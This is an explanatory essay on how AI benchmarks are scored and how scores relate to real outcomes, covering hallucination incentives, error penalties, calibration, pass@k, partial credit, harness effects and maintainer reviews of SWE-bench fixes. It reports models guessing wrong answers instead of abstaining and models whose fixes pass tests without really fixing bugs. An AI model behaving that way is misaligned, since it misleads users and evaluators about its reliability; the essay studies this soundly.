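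"Why Language Models Hallucinate" argues that scoring rules that reward guessing are one reason why language models keep "hallucinating", or stating plausible falsehoods. One model, asked for the birthday of the paper's co-author Adam Kalai and told to answer only if it knew, gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. Developers choose between versions of a model partly by benchmark scores, and a version that guesses will outscore an otherwise identical version that admits ignorance. The paper proves only that this incentive exists. It doesn't measure how much of the problem comes from developers responding to the incentive, and it also gives separate statistical reasons why models produce falsehoods before anyone has tuned them for a benchmark.

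Kalai's team checked ten influential benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The exception, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale on which admitting ignorance may score lower than a fair answer containing false details. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) reports the same lack of credit on four other well-known benchmarks, and notes that the incentive to guess is strongest in multiple choice, where even a random pick can be right. With four options, a model that knows 73% of the answers and picks at random on the rest will score about 80%.

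The remedy Kalai and colleagues propose is to charge for errors and to say so in the question. Each question states a confidence target, $t$. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs $t/(1-t)$ points. If the model's chance of being right is $p$, its expected score from answering is

$$p - (1-p)\frac{t}{1-t} = \frac{p-t}{1-t}$$

This is positive when $p$ is above $t$ and negative when it is below, so the model should answer only if it is more confident than the target. An error costs 1 point at a target of 50%, 3 points at 75% and 9 points at 90%. (The 2025 paper puts the cost at 75% at 2 points, but that is a slip, since its own formula gives 3.)

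Suppose Model A answers all 100 questions on a test and gets 60 right and 40 wrong. Model B gets 55 right and 15 wrong, and abstains on the other 30.

| Confidence target | Cost of an error | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (plain accuracy) | 0 | 60 | 55 |
| 50% | 1 | 20 | 40 |
| 75% | 3 | −60 | 10 |
| 90% | 9 | −300 | −80 |

Model A has the higher accuracy, but at a target of 75%, it loses 120 points for its 40 errors and finishes on −60, while B loses 45 points for its 15 errors and finishes on +10. A stays ahead only if the penalty per error is less than a fifth of a point, which corresponds to a target below about 17%. At 90%, both models would have scored higher by abstaining on every question, which earns 0.

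The table is unfair to A if A's instructions didn't mention the penalty. A student who knows that blanks and wrong answers both score zero should answer every question, and it would be odd to deduct marks for wrong guesses afterwards. Exams that penalise wrong answers, such as India's JEE and earlier versions of the American SAT, include the penalty in their instructions.

The Brier score already contains a rule of this kind. If a forecaster may say only 0%, 50% or 100% on yes-or-no questions, saying 50% guarantees her a Brier score of 0.25. If she believes that an event has probability $p$, saying 100% gives her an expected score of $1-p$, which is lower, and so better, than 0.25 only if $p$ is above 75%. She therefore needs the same confidence to say 100% as a model needs to answer when it loses 3 points for an error.

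Real forecasters can use the numbers in between, and their scores therefore depend on whether they said 80% or 95%. A benchmark with a single target only reveals whether a model's confidence was above or below it. Using several targets reveals more. Abstaining could equally well earn $t$ points and an error 0, which leads to the same decisions. If a benchmark with this version of the rule tried every target from 0% to 100%, and the model always answered when its confidence exceeded the target, its average score would be

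$$\frac{1 + \text{accuracy} - \text{Brier score}}{2}$$

Here the Brier score scores the model's confidence as a forecast that its own answer is right. The model would be rewarded for answering more questions correctly and for having confidence that matches how often it is right.

### Do models respond to a stated penalty?

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, tested four models from 2025 on 4,326 short factual questions, with and without a scoring rule in the instructions. Under a rule that deducts 1 point for an error, GPT-5 averaged 0.05 points per question when the instructions didn't mention scoring and 0.18 when they stated an equivalent rule. Grok 4's average rose from 0.02 to 0.22. Both models could evidently withhold some of their worse guesses, but didn't do so until the instructions stated a scoring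 rule that penalized errors.

The experiment also tested a simple way to reduce errors, in which the model answers twice and abstains if its answers disagree. With no scoring rule in the instructions, this cut errors but also lowered accuracy for all four models. Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy fell from 71% to 61%, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected the technique. Under a stated penalty of 1 point, the technique raised every model's score, with Gemini's rising from 0.46 to 0.55. Kalai and colleagues report that it also helped when errors carried no penalty, but in that case the model used a different technique, choosing the better of its two answers instead of abstaining.

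The models still answered too often, even though the instructions told them how confident they needed to be. With penalties of 3 and 9 points and without the added check, all four scored below zero, which is worse than if they had never answered.

### Benchmarks that penalise errors or report calibration

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) includes an error penalty in its main score. Its 6,000 questions cover fields such as law, health and software engineering, and models receive instructions that abstaining is better than giving a wrong answer. The score is the percentage of questions answered correctly minus the percentage answered incorrectly. A correct answer therefore adds 1 point and an error subtracts 1, which implies a confidence target of 50%. Abstentions and partly correct answers earn nothing.

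At launch, GPT-5 and Grok 4 had the highest accuracy, at 39%. But GPT-5 gave a wrong answer, rather than abstaining, on 81% of the questions it didn't get right, giving it an index of about −10. Claude 4.1 Opus had the highest index, 4.8, despite a lower accuracy of 36%. Only three of the 36 models scored above zero. As Jackson and colleagues acknowledge, a model that abstained on every question would have come fourth.

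Artificial Analysis released a revised version in October 2026. It dropped questions that had become too easy, so its scores are not comparable with the earlier ones. Artificial Analysis lists different leaders for accuracy and net score on this version. Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, at 68%, but its net score is 46, which means it answered about 22% of the questions wrongly. Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest net score, at 54, and gives a wrong answer to only 11% of the questions it doesn't get right. Together, these figures imply that it answered roughly 59% of all questions correctly and 5% wrongly.

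These two models resemble A and B. Claude Fable 5.1 is the better choice when a wrong answer does little harm, because it answers more questions correctly. Once the penalty for a wrong answer exceeds about half a point, Gemini 4 Carbon is better, and at a penalty of 3 points it leads by about 45 to 2. A third model, Gemini 4 Argon, has the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%. That rate is the share of wrong answers among all the questions the model didn't answer correctly, so a model can achieve a low rate by abstaining often, and the rate should be read alongside accuracy.

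Humanity's Last Exam requires each model to give an answer and its confidence in that answer, which makes every item a small forecast. Scale Labs ranks the models by accuracy and also shows their calibration error, the typical gap between stated confidence and the share of answers that were right, calculated as a root mean square. At the benchmark's launch, models had accuracies below 10% and calibration errors above 80 points. By autumn 2026, the leader had reached 54.8% accuracy, with a calibration error of 39 points.

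Two models just below it had almost identical accuracies, 46.50% and 46.44%, but their calibration errors were 20 and 51 points. A model that reported 97% confidence in every answer and got 46% right would have an error of 51 points. Squaring the two models' errors gives the calibration term in Murphy's formula, 0.04 and 0.26, and the uncertainty term adds about 0.25 to each. Before any reduction for discrimination, their Brier scores would be 0.29 and 0.51. A forecasting tournament would probably place the models far apart, even though they are nearly tied on accuracy.

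Ranking models by calibration error instead would be a mistake. A model that got 46% right and claimed 46% confidence every time would have an error of zero, but its confidence would be as useless as Ben's 50%. Unlike forecasters in a tournament, who all forecast the same events, each model here forecasts whether its own answers are right, so models with different accuracies face different sets of events.

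### One success in three, or three out of three

Some benchmarks give a model several attempts at each item and count the item as solved if any attempt succeeds. This measure is called pass@k, where *k* is the number of attempts. It is similar to letting a forecaster submit both 0% and 100% and keep the better one, which would guarantee a perfect record and which tournaments don't allow. A stricter benchmark measure, pass^k, requires every attempt to succeed.

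If the model in the earlier table with an 80% chance of solving each issue makes three independent attempts at an issue, it succeeds at least once 99.2% of the time ($1 - 0.2^3$) and all three times 51.2% of the time ($0.8^3$).

The right figure depends on what happens to the failures. If a program can easily check each attempt and discard the bad ones, as it can with computer-verifiable mathematical proofs, the relevant figures are the chance of at least one success and the cost of the extra attempts. A company whose model answers customers without supervision can't discard the bad answers, because customers have already received them. If the model must handle the same request correctly every time, the company needs the chance of succeeding on all attempts. Someone who will ask once and use whatever comes back needs the ordinary single-attempt rate.

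Allowing more attempts can make a weak model look strong. A model that succeeds 20% of the time has an 89% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the software developer Simon Willison listed its score on SRE-Bench, a test of working out what compiled software does, as 99.2% within four attempts. If attempts were independent and all items equally hard, a single-attempt success rate of 70% would produce that score. But a model's attempts are rarely independent, because it often repeats its mistakes, and items differ in difficulty. Without these assumptions, the single-attempt rate could be anywhere from about 25% to 99%.

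### Partial credit

Scoring rules for long tasks must specify how much credit, if any, to give work that is mostly right. OSWorld 2.0, which tests whether a model can operate ordinary computer programs, has both a full-completion score, which is the share of tasks the model finished, and a partial score, which also gives credit for progress on unfinished tasks.

An invented example of ten tasks with five steps each shows why the two cannot be compared. One model completes four steps of every task, so it finishes none of them. Another finishes four tasks and completes no steps of the other six.

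| | Partial score | Full-completion score |
|---|---|---|
| Four of five steps on every task | 80% | 0% |
| Four tasks finished, six not started | 40% | 40% |

Partial scoring and full-completion scoring can rank the same models in opposite orders, and no formula converts one score into the other. A partial score of 80% implies only that the full-completion score is at most 80%. If one company reports a partial score for its new model and another reports full completion, the difference may come entirely from the scoring rule. A partial score suits work that a person will pick up and finish, provided the remaining steps are no harder than the completed ones. It suits tasks like payments poorly, because a payment that is entered but never sent is useless to the recipient.

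Partial scores also depend on how the designers divide a task and which failures cancel the credit. Artificial Analysis describes one benchmark of office software that scores the share of a task's objectives completed without breaking certain rules. On its version of a legal benchmark built by the company Harvey, a document that meets every criterion gets no credit if it contains a material falsehood. AA-Omniscience treats "25" as partly correct when the correct answer is 24.8, but scores it zero, the same as an abstention.

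### Human baselines and harnesses in ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3, the set of unfamiliar puzzle games on which GPT-6 Astra scored very differently with two harnesses, also scores efficiency. ARC Prize had about 500 members of the public play the games before launch. The human baseline for each level is the median number of actions taken by the people who finished it. A model earns less credit if it needs more actions than the baseline, so Astra's 62.7% is not the share of games it solved.

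ARC Prize says that humans can solve 100% of the games, meaning that every game is within people's ability. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), OpenAI estimates from the records of play that the average human tester would score only 48% on the public games. Both figures can be true because the baseline leaves out everyone who failed to finish a level, and half of those who finished used at least the median number of actions. A score of 62.7% may therefore be well above a typical person's, although the 62.7% and 48% figures come from different sets of games.

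OpenAI investigated the harness because its earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had done badly. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again on each turn. It also deleted the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarized older messages instead of deleting them, as it does in its own products. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, while it produced about a sixth as much output.

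Astra's score depended more on the harness than on how much reasoning the model did. With the harness that preserved its reasoning, which ARC Prize calls the Provider Adapter, Astra scored 99.9% at best and 96.7% with reasoning effort set to "none". With the Standard harness, it scored between 17.5% at low effort and 62.7% at maximum effort.

OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gave the 99.9% near the top. Many reports compared this with 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but Sol's score came from the Standard harness, on which Astra scored 62.7%. The technology site TNW corrected this mistake in its own coverage with *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. That headline overstates the harness's effect. GPT-5.6 Sol reached only 38.3% with similar settings, though on the public games, so the harness can't account for all of Astra's 99.9%.

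ARC Prize now publishes both results. The Standard result is better for comparing models from different companies because every model uses the same interface, though it may still favour models that depend less on their hidden reasoning. The Provider Adapter result is more useful to someone who plans to use Astra with OpenAI's own features. Forecasting tournaments mostly avoid this problem because they score the submitted probability and let forecasters use any tools they like.

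### The case for simple accuracy

Right-or-wrong scoring takes little work, because a script can run the tests and count the passes, and it is hard to dispute. Once errors and abstentions have different values, someone has to decide whether "probably 1912, but I'm not certain" is an answer or an abstention, and how many points a wrong date should lose. Kalai and colleagues concede that the ideal penalty would vary with the problem, the application and the user, and that any fixed set of targets will be somewhat arbitrary. In a later paper, they accept that leaving the scoring rule unstated is closer to ordinary use, since people rarely tell a model how confident it needs to be.

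The penalty for a wrong answer should reflect how much worse it is than no answer. For some tasks the difference is close to zero, so plain accuracy is the correct rule. For example, if a company's tests reliably catch faulty software fixes before anyone uses them, a failed attempt leaves the bug in place and wastes a little computing time, which is about the same result as an abstention. The penalty should be larger when errors are hard to detect. A wrong drug dose looks just like a right one, so a doctor would be much better off with no answer.

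Users of a score also differ in how much precision they need. Koyejo points out that a development team misled by a benchmark usually loses some of its own training time. When someone uses the same score to approve a system for release, a mistake usually harms people who had no part in the measurement. A rough count of right answers may be precise enough for the team but not for the release decision.

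Evaluators can keep scoring simple and let users apply their own penalties by publishing the numbers of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions. An accuracy of 80% could mean that the model got the other 20% of questions wrong or that it abstained on all of them. If each right answer earns 1 point and each error subtracts 3 points, the model scores 20 out of 100 in the first case and 80 in the second.

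## How to test a benchmark score against real outcomes

A tournament can check Ana's 80% because she gave it to particular events before they happened. A benchmark score of 80% is the share of a fixed set of items that a model got right, not a prediction about a new task. Even the confidence levels that models output in Humanity's Last Exam apply only to that test's questions. So a score can't be well or badly calibrated for work outside the test. If a model scores 80% and then fixes half of a company's bugs, the score is still correct for the benchmark, but anyone who read it as an 80% chance of fixing each bug was mistaken.

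That reader had added a rule that the chance of success on their own tasks equals the score. Someone else might add a rule that the chance is about half the score. Either rule produces predictions that can be checked against outcomes.

### The claim, the outcome and the tasks

A claim about what a benchmark score means can be tested only if it specifies the model, the harness, the tasks, the outcome and the range of results that would support it. Suppose a company is considering a coding model that scores 80% on a benchmark, where a fix counts if it passes a set of tests. If a manager says that the benchmark is a good guide to real programming, no result could prove her wrong, because she hasn't said what a bad guide would look like. She could instead say, "When this model attempts bugs from our own projects, with our usual tools, reviewers will accept between 75% and 85% of its fixes." If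 people argue after the results are in about whether a fix counts, the claim was too vague.

The manager could make a weaker claim about order alone, such as that the higher-scoring of two models will have more of its fixes accepted. That is enough to choose between them, and it is more likely to be true, since the ranking of models on ImageNet held when a new test set lowered every score. But she couldn't use it to decide how many reviewers to hire.

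Next, the company has to choose the criterion, the outcome that the score is supposed to predict. A reviewer's decision to accept a fix is easy to collect and comes within days. A criterion closer to what the company cares about is whether the fix is still in place six months later and hasn't caused another bug, but by then a newer model may have replaced the one it tested. A reasonable compromise is to use the reviewers' decisions for every task and follow a sample of the accepted fixes for longer. If many of those fixes are later removed or cause other bugs, acceptance was a poor criterion.

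Reviewers make errors too. Having two people judge some of the same fixes shows how often they disagree, and if they agree little more than by chance, no score could predict their decisions well. Reviewers shouldn't see the test results, or the benchmark's grade will influence their decisions and make the benchmark look more accurate than it is. Mixing in fixes by the company's own programmers provides a baseline. A 50% acceptance rate for the AI's fixes is poor if reviewers accept 95% of their colleagues' work, but not if they accept 55%.

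The benchmark's own items are the easiest tasks to use because they already have tests. Sending the model's fixes for these items to reviewers would show how often a fix that passes the tests is good enough to use, but not how well the model does on the company's bugs. For that, the company should draw bugs at random from its recent records and write tests for each one, which is more work. Someone who picks the bugs by hand will probably favour those with clear descriptions, making the model look better than it should. Comparing the sample with the full records, for example on the length of the reports and the time programmers needed, would expose this. Using recent bugs also makes it less likely that the model saw their solutions in training.

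Every task then needs both a benchmark grade and an outcome. Reviewers need to see the fixes that failed the tests as well as those that passed, because otherwise nobody would find out about good fixes that the tests rejected. If the reviewers are short of time, they can judge a random sample from each group, and the company can scale up each sample's counts to match the group's full size.

### A table of grades and outcomes

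Suppose the company draws 100 bugs and the model attempts each one once. Eighty of its fixes pass the tests, and reviewers accept 48 of them. Reviewers also accept 2 of the 20 fixes that fail the tests.

| | Reviewers accept | Reviewers reject | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes the tests | 48 | 32 | 80 |
| Fails the tests | 2 | 18 | 20 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | 100 |

For this model and these bugs, a score of 80% corresponds to an acceptance rate of 50%. The 95% interval for the acceptance rate is about 40% to 60%, so chance can't explain the shortfall from the claimed 75% to 85%. Most of the gap comes from the 32 fixes that passed the tests but failed review. If reviewers rejected most of these only for ignoring the company's style, better instructions might make many of them acceptable. Fixes that leave the bug half repaired would instead suggest that the tests check too little.

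The company can also score each rule as a set of forecasts about acceptance. Giving every fix an 80% chance produces a Brier score of 0.34, worse than the 0.25 from giving every fix 50%. Using the test results improves the score to 0.21, with a 60% chance for fixes that passed (48 of 80 were accepted) and 10% for fixes that failed (2 of 20). The scores for the last two rules are optimistic because the company took their percentages from the same 100 bugs. The best rule also requires tests, so for a new bug without them the company can only forecast 50%. That forecast is calibrated but, like Ben's forecasts, does not distinguish one bug from another.

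### Predicting the next model

Now a new model arrives with a score of 90%. If reviewers accept fixes that pass and fixes that fail at the same rates as before, the predicted acceptance rate is

$$0.9 \times 0.60 + 0.1 \times 0.10 = 0.55$$

In general, a score of $s$ predicts an acceptance rate of $0.1 + 0.5s$. A score 10 percentage points higher predicts an acceptance rate 5 percentage points higher, and a perfect score predicts a rate of 60%.

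But other rules fit the first model as well as this one does. Acceptance might always be 30 points below the score, or five-eighths of it. All three rules turn 80% into 50%, and their predictions for a score of 90% are too close to tell apart easily, at 55%, 60% and 56%. An older model with a score of 40% would separate them better, because they predict 30%, 10% and 25%. One model can't show which rule is right, however many tasks it attempts, because each model provides only one observation of how scores relate to outcomes. A thousand tasks attempted by three models still provide only three observations.

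The choice of which models to hold back for testing also affects how reliable the rule looks. If the company fits the rule to a random half of the models and tests it on the other half, many of the test models will closely resemble models from the same developer in the first half, and the rule will look more reliable than it is. Holding back all of one developer's models is a harder test. Fitting the rule to older models and testing it on newer ones is closest to how the company will use it, though it leaves fewer models for the fit. If the rule has stopped working, this test will show its predictions for successive new models to be consistently too high or consistently too low.

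The prediction of 55% will be wrong if the new model has improved only at passing the tests. Its developer might have trained it on similar tests, so that its fixes work on the inputs the tests use but leave the bug in place for others. Suppose ten of the 20 fixes that failed the tests before now pass, but the reviewers find them no better. One of the ten is acceptable, as before, in line with the old rate of 2 in 20.

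| New model | Number of fixes | Predicted acceptances | Actual acceptances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes the tests | 90 | 54 | 49 |
| Fails the tests | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 100 | 55 | 50 |

The score has risen by ten points, but the acceptance rate hasn't changed. Reviewers now accept 54% of the fixes that pass, down from 60%.

With 100 tasks, however, the company probably wouldn't notice a five-point shortfall. The prediction has a margin of error of about 10 points, because the 60% and 10% come from a limited sample. If the new model attempts 100 different bugs, its measured acceptance rate also has a margin of about 10 points. The difference between the prediction and the result then has a margin of about 14 points, much larger than the shortfall. Reducing that margin to five points would take about 770 bugs for each model, and even then the company would detect a true five-point shortfall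 only about half the time.

Giving both models the same bugs allows a much smaller test, in which reviewers check the ten fixes that newly pass. The rule predicts that they will accept six, but they accept one. If each fix had a 60% chance of acceptance, one or fewer would be accepted about once in 600 tries. Even at 49%, near the bottom of the rule's interval, the chance would be only about 1%. Reviewers should also check a random sample of the new model's other fixes, since those will differ from the old model's too. Otherwise, they would miss a new model that writes better fixes while passing the same tests, which the benchmark score wouldn't show.

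The company needs to repeat some version of this test whenever it considers a new model. A rule that held for last year's models may fail for this year's, because developers can see the benchmark and train models to do well on it.

### Predicting success task by task

A rule based on the overall score gives every task the same chance of success. Estimating a separate chance for each task requires information about the task before the model attempts it. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026), in *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power*, built a system that uses such information to estimate the probability that a given model will answer each question correctly. Comparing these probabilities with the model's actual results is the closest equivalent to a calibration check in AI evaluation.

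The method starts by rating how demanding each question is. Zhou and colleagues wrote 18 scales, which cover abilities such as logical reasoning, areas of knowledge such as natural science, how unusual a question is, and how much work it involves. Each scale runs from 0 to "5 or above", and each step up is meant to represent a roughly tenfold drop in the share of people who could answer. A 19th measure records how hard the answer is to guess. The researchers used a language model, GPT-4o, to apply the scales to 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. In a sample of 900 ratings, the model's ratings agreed well with the consensus of five of the paper's authors.

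Fifteen language models then answered the questions. For each one, Zhou and colleagues trained a random forest, a statistical model that averages the predictions of many decision trees. The training data were the questions' demand levels and the language model's successes and failures. The random forest then predicted the language model's chance of success on questions outside the training data.

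One of the 15 models, a DeepSeek model with 14 billion parameters, shows why it helps to measure what questions demand. It scored 90.5% on GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics, and 13.3% on the hard part of OlymMATH, an olympiad benchmark. Both are presented as tests of mathematical reasoning, but using one score to predict the other would have given an error of about 77 points. The model's estimated level in quantitative reasoning was 4.5, meaning that it would answer about half the questions at that level correctly. A typical GSM8K question demands level 2, while OlymMATH's hard questions demand around 4 or 5 on some scales.

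Zhou and colleagues measured discrimination with AUROC. This is the chance that the system gave a higher probability of success to a randomly chosen question the model answered correctly than to a randomly chosen one it got wrong. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ordering scores 1. In the company's example, knowing whether a fix passed the tests gives an AUROC of 0.66 for predicting acceptance. Zhou and colleagues' calibration error is the plain average of the gaps between predicted and actual success rates, in percentage points.

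In three increasingly difficult tests, the system had to predict success on new questions from familiar tasks, on unseen tasks, and on unseen benchmarks. The table compares the system with a language model trained to predict success from the text of the question. The figures come from an earlier version of the paper by Zhou and colleagues (2025) and are averages over the 15 models, weighted toward the more accurate ones.

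| New to the system | Demand levels: AUROC | Demand levels: calibration error | Question text: AUROC | Question text: calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions only | 0.84 | 1.1 | 0.84 | 4.3 |
| Whole tasks | 0.81 | 2.2 | 0.79 | 7.5 |
| Whole benchmarks | 0.75 | 3.7 | 0.69 | 12.1 |

On familiar tasks, both methods separate easy questions from hard ones equally well, but the probabilities based on demand levels are more accurate. On new benchmarks, the method based on demand levels is better at both. A random forest that used a numerical summary of each question's words fell to an AUROC of 0.48 on new benchmarks, slightly worse than guessing. It had presumably learned which topics and phrases went with success on the old benchmarks, and these didn't predict success on the new ones. A model's average accuracy can help someone choose between models, but its AUROC as a predictor of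 success on individual questions is always 0.5, because it gives every question the same chance.

An AUROC of 0.75 means that, given a random success and a random failure, the system rates the failure as more likely to succeed about one time in four. That is useful for sending a question to the model most likely to answer it, but too unreliable where one failure does serious harm. The average calibration error can be small even when the system is too optimistic about one kind of task and too pessimistic about another, because those errors cancel. Users should therefore check the error on their own kind of task.

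Prediction was also weaker for some of the strongest models. For OpenAI's o1, the most accurate of the 15, AUROC fell from 0.85 on familiar tasks to 0.71 on new benchmarks, while for GPT-4o it fell only from 0.88 to 0.83. Zhou and colleagues think one reason is that their collection has too few very hard questions, so the system had few examples of the best models failing. They accept that their scales need to extend further upwards. The problem has probably grown, since current models are much stronger than o1.

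The biggest limitation for someone like the manager is that the outcome was still a benchmark grade. Zhou and colleagues left out tasks with long answers or several valid ones, which would exclude most software fixes, and they used a language model to mark the answers. They tested the system on benchmarks that were new to it, but not on work outside benchmarks. But the method only needs an outcome that is either a success or a failure, such as a reviewer's decision. The company could rate the demands of its past bugs, train a predictor on the reviewers' decisions and test it on later bugs, though it would need many more than 100 bugs.

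### Predicting one benchmark from others

Collecting real outcomes is slow and expensive, while public leaderboards list scores for hundreds of models for free, so researchers often test whether benchmarks predict each other. In these studies, the "outcome" is a model's score on a benchmark that wasn't used to make the prediction, ideally one that resembles paid work.

Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, used Artificial Analysis's leaderboard from 6 July 2026. Zhu classed four of its 12 benchmarks as economic because they imitate professional work or multi-step work with software tools. The main analysis covers the 96 model configurations (each a model at one reasoning setting) that had scores on all 12. Configurations that did well on one benchmark tended to do well on the others, with an average rank correlation of 0.79.

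Zhu used factor analysis, which looks for a few underlying quantities that explain the correlations between benchmark scores. A single factor accounted for 74.5% of the variation that the benchmarks share. This figure comes from an analysis with three factors, although all of Zhu's criteria for how many factors to keep supported only one. The economic benchmarks did not form a separate factor under the rule Zhu had set in advance.

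Zhu then predicted each economic benchmark from the other 11. The usual measure of success is R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than predicting the average score for every model.

| Used to predict an economic benchmark | R² |
|---|---|
| Release date and model scale only | 0.459 |
| Average score on the other benchmarks | 0.771 |
| Several factors from the other benchmarks | 0.808 |

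A plain average of the other scores therefore predicts a benchmark score well, and using several factors improves the prediction slightly. If scores on a benchmark had a standard deviation of 15 points, the typical error would shrink from about 7.1 points to 6.5. The improvement was statistically clear with the linear methods that predicted best, but with methods based on decision trees, the plain average did better. The first factor alone predicted much worse than the plain average, with an R² of only 0.110, so the 74.5% doesn't measure how well that factor predicts scores.

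These results can help someone estimate a missing score or decide whether a leaderboard needs another benchmark. They are weaker evidence about whether economic benchmarks measure something distinct, because the 11 predictors always included the other three economic benchmarks. Zhu notes that leaving out all four at once would have been a stronger test.

Prediction was much less reliable in a study of narrower abilities. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Gevers and Daelemans, 2026) examined whether four well-known tests of common sense predict performance on eight tasks that seem to need it, such as recognising sarcasm or working out what a character wrongly believes. The study used 23 openly available models from six families. The researchers fitted each prediction to five families and tested it on the sixth, so they never predicted a model's performance using data from its own family.

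Adding commonsense scores to model size and scores on unrelated tests made predictions much better, and consistently so, for two of the eight tasks. On the task about false beliefs, R² rose from −0.28, which is worse than predicting the average for every model, to 0.48. On a task about whether physical events in a story make sense, it rose from 0.04 to 0.45. Predictions for a third task, on what a sentence takes for granted, improved less but consistently. For sarcasm and one test of social understanding, every prediction was worse than predicting the average. Someone using a commonsense benchmark to pick a model for one of these tasks would often pick badly, because the top three models on the benchmark and the top three on the task had only about one in common.

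Gevers and Daelemans also tested repaired versions of the four benchmarks, in which items had been removed or reworded to fix known faults. The repairs did not improve prediction. One reworded version, which Gevers and Daelemans had helped create, had a correlation of 0.35 with the false-belief task, compared with 0.88 for the original. Fixing errors may still be worthwhile, but a benchmark's builders can't assume that it will make the benchmark better at predicting performance on other tasks.

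Some tasks had as few as 31 items, and with only 23 models, real relationships could easily go undetected. None of the correlations remained statistically significant when Gevers and Daelemans controlled for model size, family and general ability together. The eight tasks are also test sets in which the model chooses among fixed answers, so real conversations might give different results.

### Why agreement among benchmarks is not enough

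Benchmark scores can correlate with each other for reasons that have little to do with the work a buyer has in mind. One reason is that newer models tend to score higher on everything. In Zhu's data, release date accounted for about half of the variation in the leading factor. Some of this is real progress, since newer models benefit from better data and training. But anything that has grown steadily over the same years, probably including the number of electric cars in the world, will also correlate with the scores.

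Removing the effect of release date lowered the leading factor's share from 74.5% to 59.6%. Zhu had committed in advance to calling the effect large only if the drop reached 15 points, and so reported the 14.9-point drop as a failure. Setting the threshold in advance made it possible for the claim to fail. The size of the effect is uncertain anyway, because the 95% interval runs from a 5-point rise to a 33-point drop. Release date can't help a buyer choose between models released in the same month, so the buyer needs to know whether benchmarks still predict anything after its effect is removed. The models on offer may also have nearly equal scores, and a correlation measured across strong and weak models can be much lower among the leaders.

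A second reason is that benchmarks share scoring methods. Desai and colleagues compared 56 benchmarks and found that "reasoning" and "knowledge" tests rank models alike. They also examined a smaller group of benchmarks that used different formats. Two benchmarks agreed more if they had the same format, such as multiple choice or written answers marked by a language model, or if they were meant to measure the same thing, but format mattered about twice as much. Some of the agreement between benchmarks may therefore reflect how well models handle a format, or which answers a particular kind of grader scores highly. Desai and colleagues did not remove the effect of general ability, so we can't tell from their results how much agreement each cause produces.

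Even strong agreement between two benchmarks puts only loose limits on how well either one predicts an outcome. Let $r_{AB}$ be the correlation between benchmarks A and B, and $r_{BO}$ the correlation between B and the outcome. The correlation between A and the outcome can then lie anywhere in the range

$$r_{AB}\,r_{BO} \pm \sqrt{(1-r_{AB}^2)(1-r_{BO}^2)}$$

If benchmarks A and B correlate at 0.79, the average in Zhu's data, and B is known to correlate at 0.5 with reviewers' acceptance of fixes, A's correlation with acceptance could still be anything from −0.14 to 0.93. If nobody has measured acceptance for any benchmark, the correlation between A and B does not limit that range. The same applies to scales that merge many benchmarks into one number, such as Epoch AI's Capabilities Index. Zhu accepts that neither of the study's tests can show whether scores predict performance on real professional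 tasks.

In the company's example, a second coding benchmark would probably have given a similar result. If it also graded fixes by running tests, the new model's skill at passing tests would have raised both scores. The manager might then have taken the second score as independent confirmation of the first, even though the reviewers would still have accepted 50% of the fixes.

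## What comparisons with real outcomes have found

For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, had four maintainers of projects in the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified review 296 fixes by AI models, 265 of which had passed the benchmark's tests. A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change to a project's code. The maintainers decided whether they would accept each fix without knowing whether a person or a model had written it. They would have rejected roughly half of the fixes that passed, even after METR allowed for inconsistency in their decisions.

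To measure that inconsistency, METR also showed the maintainers 47 human fixes that the projects had already accepted. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so that a rate of 34% counts as 50%. The models' acceptance rates were on average 24 percentage points below their test scores after this adjustment, and 35 points below without it.

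Fussiness about details explains only some of the maintainers' rejections. They rated about 85% of the human fixes as at least 80% of the way to something they would accept. When METR applied this lower bar to the models, they still scored only about half as high as they had on the tests. Some of the rejected fixes were only untidy or ignored the project's conventions, but others broke unrelated code or failed to solve the original problem.

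The invented company worried that a new model might pass more tests without writing more acceptable fixes. Something close to that happened in the study. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests on 51 of the 95 issues and Claude Opus 4 on 60, but the acceptance rate barely rose. The gain came mostly from replacing fixes that failed the tests with fixes that passed but had poor code quality.

For the five models and three projects studied, someone who read a SWE-bench Verified score as an acceptance rate would have expected nearly twice as many good fixes as the maintainers found. The models date from mid-2024 to late 2025, and the newest is Claude Sonnet 4.5. The three projects are a quarter of those in the benchmark. The human fixes changed only about 17 lines of code on average, so the gap could be different for larger changes. The models also had one attempt each, whereas a human programmer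 would normally read the maintainer's comments and try again.

### When a person has to use the model

Many people ask a model for advice instead of handing it a whole task. The result then depends on what they tell the model and what they do with its answer, and most benchmarks don't test either.

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this matters in medicine. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about everyday health problems and agreed on the right response to each, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that might be responsible. The researchers then asked 1,298 people in the UK to imagine that they had the symptoms, choose a response and name the conditions they had considered. The researchers randomly assigned each person to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or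 whatever they would normally use at home, usually a search engine or a health website.

Given the full scenarios, the models named at least one relevant condition 94.9% of the time. People using the same models did so less than 34.5% of the time. People without a model did better than those using one, with 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition. The models alone chose the right response 56.3% of the time, and their users did so less than 44.2% of the time, about the same as people without a model.

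The transcripts show where the correct answers went missing.

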